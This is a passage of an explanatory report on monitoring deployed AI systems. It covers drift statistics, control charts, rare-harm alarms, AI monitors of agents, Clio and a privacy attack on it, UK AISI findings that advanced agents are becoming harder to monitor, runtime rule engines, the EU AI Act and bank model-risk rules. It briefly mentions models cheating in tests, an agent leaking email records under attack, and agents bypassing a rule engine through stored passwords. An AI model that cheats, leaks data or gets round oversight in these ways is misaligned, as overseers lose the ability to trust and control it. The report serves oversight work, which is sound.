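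Small changes need particular care because they add up. Suppose the hospital reopens the approval whenever an update lowers the model's detection rate by two points or more. Ten updates that each lower the rate by one point would take it from 94% to 84%, and the hospital would never reopen the approval. The analysts should therefore compare each new version with the one the reviewers approved, as well as with the one before it.

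## How is a system monitored once it is in use?

Monitoring starts with a *baseline*, a record of how the approved system performed. The organisation then logs what the system does, chooses what to measure, has people check a sample and finds out which results were right. It compares the figures with its thresholds and reports them. Any of these steps can go wrong, usually for ordinary reasons.

### From baseline to report

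The triage model's baseline is the 94% from its review. If the reviewers measured it on 1,200 intensive-care patients, chance alone could have shifted it by about 1.3 percentage points either way, so a later figure of 93% would not show a decline. The reviewers also measured it before nurses were acting on the ratings. The hospital should therefore measure it again in the first months of live use, before the patients or the software have had much time to change.

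A useful log holds each patient's inputs, the recommended level, the model version and the level the nurse chose. An AI agent needs a fuller record because it takes actions as well as giving answers. Engineers use *logs* for single events, *metrics* for quantities such as cost or delay, and *traces* to link the steps of one task in order. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, argue that without a trace nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. They work for a company that makes a tracing tool, but they acknowledge that recording an agent's actions does not prevent them.

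Logs often have gaps. When the hospital's new bedside monitors failed to send oxygen readings, an analyst could have spotted the fault within days if the log had marked the readings as missing. If the software had filled each gap with a normal value, the log would have looked complete. Large systems spread their records over many servers, so the records are hard to piece together. A safeguard may also miss a whole group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which lasted about eleven months.

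It is easy to choose a bad measure. The hospital could raise its 94% to 100% by having the model place every patient at level 1. It also needs to track the share of all patients placed at levels 1 and 2, to check whether the first figure has improved in a way that makes everyone wait longer. Practitioners who spoke to Rao and colleagues named two general forms of this problem. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of studying whatever data are easiest to get.

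People also need to check a sample, because automatic measures miss some faults. Each month, two experienced nurses might read the notes of 200 patients and assign levels without seeing the model's, since seeing its answer first might lead them to agree with it. A fault that affected one patient in 20 would almost certainly appear in the sample, but one that affected one in 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of appearing. Adding more patients who are over 80 or speak little English helps if the hospital already knows which groups to worry about.

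The nurses can give only an opinion, so the hospital also needs the *true outcomes*, or what actually happened to the patients. It knows by the next day who went to intensive care. It may wait weeks to learn that a patient it sent home has died, and it may never find out if the patient went elsewhere. Suppose it tracks deaths within 90 days, and the model gets a bad update on 1 January. The figures for January's patients will not be complete until about the end of April, and by then the model will have rated 20,000 people. For some systems, no true outcome ever becomes available. For example, people may never agree on whether a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce.

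Outcomes can also mislead, because the model's ratings affect them. If a level 1 rating gets a patient treated so quickly that she never needs intensive care, an analyst may count the rating as a false alarm.

Finally, the analyst compares each figure with its threshold and reports the result. An average can hide a problem in one group, as it did with the patients over 80, so the clinical lead should also see the figure for each age group.

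### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues catalogue such difficulties in a report that NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. They used this material to derive six categories of monitoring, which the triage model can illustrate.

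| Category | Question | What the hospital might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of intensive-care patients at level 1 or 2 |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Downtime, and share of visits with missing readings |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often nurses overrule recommendations that later prove wrong |
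| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to log in from unknown accounts |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Number of ratings for patients under 18, which should be zero |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Deaths among emergency patients across the region |

Rao and colleagues found that practitioners' monitoring problems differed by category. For functionality, practitioners worried less about what to measure than about how to measure it. They lacked good sets of correct answers, agreed baselines and ways to detect drift. For compliance, they were mostly unsure what to look for. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature and drew the widest range of complaints, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Papers gave more attention to security. Some practitioners pointed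 out that their organisations cannot monitor AI that staff use on personal devices.

Basic questions remain open, including who should do the monitoring and how often. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked.

AI 800-4 shows how often people raised a problem, which is a poor guide to how much harm the problem does. Rao and colleagues worked from notes and written comments, without recordings, and included no papers released after June 2025. AI 800-4 is still a useful checklist for an organisation that has so far monitored only accuracy and downtime.

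### Watching inputs while outcomes are late

While they wait for true outcomes, analysts can watch the model's inputs and scores. A common tool is the *population stability index*, long used in credit scoring. The analyst sorts cases into bands and notes each band's share at approval, *q*, and its share now, *p*. The index is the sum of (*p* − *q*) · ln(*p*/*q*) over all bands. A band whose share has not changed adds zero, and a band whose share has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount, so gains and losses cannot cancel out. By custom, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as little change.

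Suppose that at approval the triage model put 50% of patients in its low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band contributes (0.40 − 0.50) · ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.022, to the index. The middle band contributes nothing and the high band about 0.041. The total is about 0.063, well below 0.1, although the high-risk band has grown by half. In a department with 5,000 patients a month, that is 500 more high-risk patients every month, far too many to be explained by chance.

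A small clinic has the opposite problem. With 50 patients a month and ten equal bands, the index would average about 0.18 from random variation alone, so it would set off an alarm in most months even if nothing were wrong. An organisation should therefore set its own threshold based on how many cases it has and how large a change would matter.

The index also does not detect concept drift. In the invented example, an index of the chest-pain patients' readings would have stayed near zero after the day ward opened, even though the model's predictions for them had become far too high.

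### Random variation and repeated checks

Even when the hospital has true outcomes, the detection rate it measures each month will vary by chance. Suppose 100 patients a month go to intensive care. If the model's true detection rate is still 94%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100), or about 2.4 percentage points. A *control chart* plots each month's rate against limits that usually lie three standard deviations from the baseline. The lower limit here is about 87%, and the measured rate for an unchanged model would fall below it only about once in 30 years.

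The hospital's earlier threshold of 90% is much more sensitive than the control chart. An unchanged model would fall below it in about 4% of months, so the hospital would have more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm each year. But if the true rate fell to 86%, the 90% threshold would probably detect the drop in the first month, while the control chart would take about two months on average. A department that can investigate an alarm in an afternoon may well prefer the 90% threshold.

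Slow declines are harder to catch. If the true rate slipped to 91%, the control chart would take more than a year, on average, to raise an alarm. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. At 94%, the model should miss six of the 100 patients. Each month the analyst subtracts 7.5 (the expected six plus an allowance for chance) from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 10.

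Suppose the model misses 9, 8, 10, 9, 10 and 10 patients in six successive months. The running totals are 1.5, 2, 4.5, 6, 8.5 and 11, so the alarm goes off in the sixth month, even though the detection rate never fell below 90%. With these settings, the CUSUM would take about seven months on average to detect a fall to 91%, and it would raise false alarms about as rarely as the control chart.

Every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an organisation has 200 AI systems and checks 20 measures on each every month, it makes 4,000 checks. With limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline, each check has about a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the organisation should expect about 11 a month even when nothing has changed. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, using it on one measure every day is more likely than not to produce a false alarm within two weeks.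 Analysts can set wider limits or wait for a second bad result, but both also delay real alarms.

### Rare harms among a million sessions

False alarms are a much bigger problem when a monitor looks for something rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million sessions, and in 100 of them the user is doing something harmful, such as preparing a fraud. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It finds 90 of the 100 frauds and also flags about 10,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. The maker could truthfully call the monitor 99% accurate. (A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.)

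Real harms can be even rarer than this. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations, so the estimate is based on a handful of cases. At that rate, the same monitor would catch 18 violations and raise 10,000 false alarms.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the 10,000 or so alarms in the fraud example would take about 840 hours to review. A company with a million sessions a day would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. They would see about 110 harmless sessions for every harmful one, and after a long run of false alarms they might easily dismiss a real one.

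Companies can add a second, more thorough check that examines only the flagged sessions. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which would take about 15 hours to review. The second check would also miss nine more frauds, bringing the total missed to 19 of the 100. Because it runs on only 1% of sessions, the company can use a slower and more expensive method.

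This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. If both are language models that mistake crime fiction for real crime, the second may confirm many of the first one's errors. If it confirmed half of them, reviewers would still face about 5,000 false alarms. A second check of a different kind, such as one based on payment records, might be more useful than a slightly better model.

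### AI models as monitors

People cannot read a million sessions a day, so companies use AI models to do much of the reading. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another. The monitor reviews the other agent's actions and the text it writes while planning them, and can block an action before the action does harm.

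An organisation needs to know how often such a monitor is wrong. UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating by models in its tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. They treat its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. The method is sensible, but people may find the obvious cases first, so the monitor may miss more in practice than estimated.

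AI judges also have biases. Dussert reviews research showing that their verdicts can depend on the order of the material or on an answer's length or style. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, AI evaluators favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. Combining judges from several model families may reduce this problem.

Dussert's own system, GovLLM, monitors language models in use with a panel of such judges. For a particular use, an organisation lists criteria such as transparency and data protection, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. The judges score each reply on every criterion, and GovLLM combines the scores into a weighted total. A model that falls below the minimum on any criterion receives no more requests for that use, however high its total. If the judges disagree by more than a set amount, GovLLM sends the case to a person.

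The tests covered a small part of this design. Four small language models, running on a laptop, answered yes-or-no checklists about 49 annotated pairs of prompts and replies. They agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert did not test GovLLM in a live workplace or check whether disagreement between judges identifies the replies that a person should see.

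Dussert chose small models as judges partly so that an organisation could run them on its own computers and keep its data there. Larger models might do much better, but with judges this weak, it would be rash to let the system withdraw a model automatically.

### Looking for patterns across conversations

A monitor that checks one session at a time may miss abuse that is visible only across many accounts. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that looks for such patterns. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts can then browse the groups without reading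 the conversations.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a company with a million conversations a day could analyse them all for about $180,000 a year.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

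Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing safety filters. The filters had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also flagged only 31% of one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. It is unclear how many of the rest should have been flagged, because Tamkin and colleagues treated another model's ratings as the correct answers.

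Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it cannot reliably find a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove a kind of behaviour is absent. It can help a company decide what its other monitors should look for, but it does not replace them.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a model's training, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

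Clio's privacy protections depend on why Anthropic is using it. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups. But when staff use Clio to investigate abuse, they skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic would struggle to ban abusive accounts without this link, but users who have read only about the anonymous version might be surprised by it.

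Outside researchers have also challenged the anonymous version. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical chats. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, starting from a person's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack would be and acknowledged the general risk.

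Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and used it to open some of its data to outsiders. In the pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside institutions designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data, drawing about 250,000 conversations for each study and excluding business customers. Outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover an attacker like theirs. Both results can be true, because an audit rules out only the attacks the auditors tried or considered.

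Business customers often want the AI company to keep none of their data. That makes misuse harder to detect, because someone using a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee until a monitor compares their activity over time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The data needed to detect misuse would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the system would become available to customers in phases, starting later that autumn. This would reduce the amount of sensitive data Anthropic holds, although software would still have to examine the data.

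The invented hospital has an easier problem. It already holds its patients' records, so letting its own analyst use them adds little risk, but sending them to the vendor every month would add much more. The hospital could instead calculate the detection rates itself and send the vendor only the totals.

### Cost

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that monitoring is expensive, especially when AI agents work on long tasks and when people have to check the results. Qualified staff are also hard to find. A large company can spread the cost of its software over millions of users, but a small hospital needs much the same analysis as a large hospital and has fewer patients to spread the cost over.

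Vendors could share the work by monitoring the same model across many hospitals. They could quickly spot a broken data feed or a shift in scores, and pooled figures would vary less by chance. But the hospitals hold the data on what happened to patients, and a pooled average could hide a fault at one hospital. Hospitals would therefore still have to do some monitoring themselves, although calculating a monthly detection rate and checking for missing readings need not take long. For a low-risk tool, such as one that suggests titles for internal memos, a way for staff to report problems may be enough.

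### When monitors become less reliable

UK AISI's evidence on the most advanced models is discouraging. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how the sources of information that oversight relies on could degrade. The institute then tracked them in its tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

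The finding concerns advanced AI agents and has little bearing on a triage model that turns a patient's readings into a number. It also does not mean that monitors of advanced agents have stopped working. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, so better techniques may make up for some of the decline.

But a monitor that works well on one model may work less well on the next. Suppose the monitor in the fraud example catches only 60% of harmful sessions after the chatbot moves to a new model. It would then find 60 frauds instead of 90, while still raising about 10,000 false alarms. The total number of alarms would fall by only 0.3%, so the reviewers would probably not notice. To detect the change, the company would have to test the monitor on known harmful cases whenever it changes the model.

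## Who acts when monitoring finds a problem, and by what means?

The nurses in the triage case suspected a fault and told the IT help desk, which could not withdraw the model. Sending the same desk a monthly monitoring chart would not have got the model withdrawn either. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) separates monitoring, which reports how a system behaves, from assurance, which decides whether the system may stay in use. Alsayed argues that much AI governance stops at monitoring. Alsayed works for an AI assurance firm and tried the proposal only on facial recognition, but practitioners similarly complained to Rao and colleagues about anomalies that nobody knew how to handle.

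An organisation needs a named person with the power to stop the system, because problems can happen at night, when a committee can't meet. It should set thresholds for action beforehand, or people will argue during the incident about whether the problem is serious enough. Staff also need a fallback they have practised recently.

The person who stops the system needs protection from blame. A shutdown immediately causes queues or lost sales that everyone can see, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. If the alarm turns out to be false, colleagues can easily blame whoever acted on it.

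### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a non-AI program that sends orders to the exchanges, traded by mistake for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes the incident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

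The fault began with an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace it and reused the flag that had turned the old function on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. As a result, the router made over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

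From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or block orders.

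The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop tied to the account's limit would have acted within about a second, far faster than any person. (The account also held other positions, so a limit that tight might sometimes have interrupted normal trading.)

Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because those servers began to run the old function too.

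Knight's compliance staff assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule. Periodic reviews followed, and the chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. None of these reviews covered the possibility that the router itself might malfunction. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed the system involved without considering whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

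Knight's experience is a better guide to responding to AI faults than to detecting them. A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed Knight's problem, but no equally simple count reveals that a triage model misjudges infections without fever. Whether or not software uses machine learning, a response can fail because alerts go unread, limits don't block anything or the rollback hasn't been tested. AI agents can also act faster than people can diagnose a fault.

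### A complete rule for the triage model

The hospital could write its main rule like this:

> On the first working day of each month, the analyst calculates what share of the previous month's intensive-care patients the model had placed at level 1 or 2. If the share is below 90%, the analyst phones the clinical lead of the emergency department that day. Within 24 hours of the call, the clinical lead either switches the tool off or requires a second nurse to approve every level 4 or 5 rating. If the share is below 85%, the clinical lead must switch the tool off. If the clinical lead has recorded no decision after 24 hours, the on-call engineer switches it off. Only the reviewers may lift these measures. The hospital will not discipline anyone who switches the tool off in good faith.

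A deputy stands in for the clinical lead when the lead is away. The engineer's duty makes the safer outcome the default if nobody decides.

The 85% shutdown threshold should match how well nurses do without the tool. If reviewers found during the silent evaluation that nurses working alone placed 85% of these patients at level 1 or 2, switching the tool off at 88% would leave patients worse off, even though the model had fallen well below its original 94%. With only 100 intensive-care patients a month, a model slightly better than the nurses will sometimes score below 85% by chance, so the hospital has to accept a few unnecessary shutdowns. The nurses' rate may also have changed after two years with the tool, which the department could check by working one shift a month without it.

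As calculated earlier, an unchanged model would fall below 90% in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the department places 35% of its patients at levels 4 and 5, as the departments Levin and colleagues studied did, the second nurse would then have to check about 58 patients a day, which would take about two hours at two minutes each.

This rule would have caught the 86% in spring, but it can be a month late, so the hospital also needs quicker rules for faults that show up sooner. For example, if more than 2% of a day's visits lacked an oxygen reading, the on-call engineer might have until the end of the shift to repair the feed or suspend the tool.

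### Limiting, changing and stopping a live system

A *staged rollout*, or gradual release, limits how many people a fault can harm. It also delays good updates, and the organisation has to run two versions at once. The early stages help only if people use the new function during them. Knight installed its new code over several days from 27 July, but the orders that needed it first arrived on 1 August, so the early stages did not expose the fault.

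A small stage can also include too few cases to reveal a drop in performance. If the hospital gave version 2.0 to one patient in ten, that group would include about ten intensive-care patients a month. On average, the model would miss 0.6 of them at a detection rate of 94% and 1.4 at 86%. Random variation could easily hide that difference. The hospital would learn more by running version 2.0 silently on every patient while nurses continued to see version 1.0.

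Permissions determine which data and tools a system can use, and usage limits determine how much it can do with them. Both controls limit the damage even when nobody understands the fault. With a limit of $50 per refund, the refund agent's ten mistakes a day would cost at most $500 instead of $5,000, but customers with larger claims would have to wait for a person.

A limit stops only the actions it applies to. An agent limited to $50 per payment can still pay the same customer ten times, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Knight had a control on how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss.

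*Change control* requires a recorded approval for every change to a live system, and any change on the list of re-review triggers goes back to the reviewers. This could have stopped the unreviewed edit to Grok's prompt. It also slows urgent repairs, so many organisations will want an emergency route, in which one authorised person makes the change and reviewers examine it the next day. Someone should count how often staff use that route, because people with deadlines may come to prefer it.

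Change control can miss a change that someone forgot to make. A record of approved changes at Knight would have shown the new code as approved, and only a check of all eight servers would have found the old code on the last one. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the episode.

Rollback shortens the time a faulty version stays in use, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. The organisation has to keep the old version, its settings and any data it needs, and rehearse restoring it. Rollback can fail because the surroundings have changed since the old version last ran, as at Knight, where the old code had become dangerous in combination with a reused switch. Restoring an old version can also bring back security flaws that the new one had fixed.

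Shutting down a system prevents it from causing further harm but also removes its benefits. The SEC concluded that Knight Capital's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the fallback is tolerable, it is usually better to shut the system down before diagnosing the problem.

Stopping an AI system suddenly can itself cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete, so engineers need to define safe stopping points beforehand. Sometimes a partial shutdown, such as withdrawing recommendations for the oldest patients, is enough.

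### When a person must approve each action

An organisation can also require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. This makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as a large payment or the deletion of records. This check takes staff time, and it fails if the reviewer approves bad actions.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks this failure is common. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the policies assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. One everyday reason, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases and tight schedules. Green thinks such a policy can make things worse because it lends legitimacy to a faulty algorithm.

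Experiments give Green some support. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. He also cites studies going back to 1999 which found that people often misjudge an algorithm's quality and make poor decisions about when to correct it. One possible explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

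Participants in an online experiment usually have less at stake and less information than a nurse. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, information the triage model doesn't have. The studies are therefore a reason to test human review in each setting, not proof that it always fails.

Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers but overturns a share *s* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* · *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) · *s*.

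As a system improves, a reviewer who used to reduce errors can start to add them. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the wrong answers and overturns 2% of the right ones. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer cuts errors from 20 to about 12 in every 100 cases. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the reviewer raises errors from 2 to about 3 in every 100.

However, some errors cost more than others. If a wrongly approved payment costs 50 times as much as a wrongly delayed one, the reviewer is well worth having even at the 2% error rate.

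Reviewers' time also limits how many actions they can check. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each one will need more than eight hours. If only 20 of those actions are irreversible and only those need approval, the person can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours.

Review is therefore most likely to help when errors are common or very serious, and when the reviewer has time, a clear standard and information the system lacks. Walter recommends relying on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An organisation could get that proof by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would also need to count how often they overturn correct answers.

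### Enforcing rules on agents while they run

Because people can approve only a few of an agent's actions, engineers can put a program between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, such as a payment, the program checks it against the rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent cannot get an exception to a fixed rule by arguing for one, but it may bypass the program if it can reach the same tool another way, such as with a stored password.

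Marín and Chaudhary argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) that fixed rules are not enough, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action is acceptable on its own. A transfer of $4,800 may look normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. They point out that a typical rule engine, such as the one in Amazon's platform for agents, checks each request separately, without using any record of earlier ones.

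Agents can also go wrong quickly. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' performance typically began to decline after 73 interactions. They also cite a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked agents in a live laboratory. One agent disclosed 124 email records in response to an unauthorised request, and others got stuck in loops, one of which lasted nine days.

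Their system, RiskGate, estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, *S*, and an upper limit, *B*, on the risk that RiskGate cannot directly observe. It allows an action only if *S* is at least *B* plus a safety margin. *B* is the sum of three estimates: how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from its normal pattern, how unequally the system treats different groups of people, and how suspicious the action looks as part of a sequence.

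In an invented example, *S* is 0.80, the three risks are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, and the margin is 0.05. The risks and margin add up to 0.30, which is below *S*, so RiskGate allows the transfer. If the fifth transfer in a row raises the sequence risk to 0.70, the total becomes 0.90, which is above *S*, so RiskGate blocks that transfer.

Each stage of RiskGate can tighten the limits set by earlier stages but never loosen them, and shutdown is the last resort. This stops an attacker from manipulating the system into gradually loosening its limits. But false alarms also tighten the limits. If each one cut a $500 payment limit by a tenth, 20 false alarms would reduce it to about $61. A person would eventually have to decide whether to restore the limit, which again requires a named owner.

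Marín and Chaudhary have built RiskGate as a software library, worked through two attacks on paper and argued that it covers published types of agent failure. They have not yet measured how many bad actions it blocks, or how many good ones it blocks by mistake. They prove that the system always has a permitted move, but shutting the agent down counts as one. They say they prefer false alarms to missed dangers, although the part of the system that learns its thresholds seems to penalise a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly.

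Dussert proposes a life cycle for language models with similar aims. A model would have to pass tests and then get a person's approval before use, and it would go into quarantine if its behaviour drifted. GovLLM would also consider trends, so it could select a model with an improving score over one with a higher but falling score. Dussert left testing this use of trends for future work.

For now, there is a stronger case for fixed permissions and limits than for these adaptive systems. If the payment software rejects refunds above $50, the agent cannot issue one through it, whatever the agent has been told. An adaptive system depends on its estimates, and nobody has yet shown how often those estimates are right.

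### What the EU AI Act requires after sale

The EU AI Act makes some of these measures legal duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses it is the *deployer*. In the triage case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

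Article 9 requires risk management to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating, so a single review before sale would not satisfy it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System* reproduces the wording.

The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Deployers may supply the data, and the triage vendor would depend on the hospital for data on patients' outcomes.

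Providers must report serious incidents to the national authorities. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines these as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

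For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers other incidents. (California has separate incident rules for AI developers.)

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example if it gets no answer within 24 hours. The hospital therefore needs to know whom to call at the vendor before anything goes wrong.

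The authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures. These deadlines suit investigation better than emergency action. The triage model rates about 2,500 patients in 15 days, so someone at the hospital or the vendor must be able to stop it long before an authority does.

The provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This requirement should not delay a shutdown, but engineers would be wise to save the faulty version and its logs before rolling the system back.

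The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that this covers changes that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, such as new software architecture, and changes to the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the resulting changes are exempt if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

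Version 2.0 of the triage model might well count as a substantial modification. The addition of the nursing home's patients would not, because neither the software nor its purpose changed, and the law would leave that problem to risk management and monitoring. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

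The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Article 9 and the other core requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices (National Law Review).

It is less clear when the other duties start to apply. The amendments did not postpone the articles on monitoring, incident reports and new assessments, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that monitoring and incident reporting already apply to AI in certain regulated products. But the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. It is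 hard to see how an authority could fully enforce the monitoring duty before those rules apply.

The Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on incident reports, and published only a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Its guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027.

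Many older systems may remain exempt from these duties for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, one unit sold before those dates is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A vendor could therefore keep selling an unchanged triage tool after 2028 without the Act's monitoring duties, even if the hospitals' patients changed. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

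## How do banks combine model review with continuing controls?

Banks combined model review with continuing checks long before the EU's AI Act required this. A large bank uses statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate its losses and spot fraud. A slightly wrong model can lose the bank money on thousands of loans before anyone notices, so banks have their own financial reasons to keep checking.

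The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives the history of US guidance on model risk in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC published guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, it joined the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in issuing broader guidance, known as SR 11-7. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted that guidance in 2017. Under SR 11-7, approval was one step in a model's life. Regulators asked banks to validate models before use, compare their predictions with actual outcomes, and check at least once a year that each model still worked as intended.

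On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps most of the old steps but sets no fixed interval for checks. Each bank decides how closely to watch a model, based on how much damage the model could do.

### One credit model from inventory to recalibration

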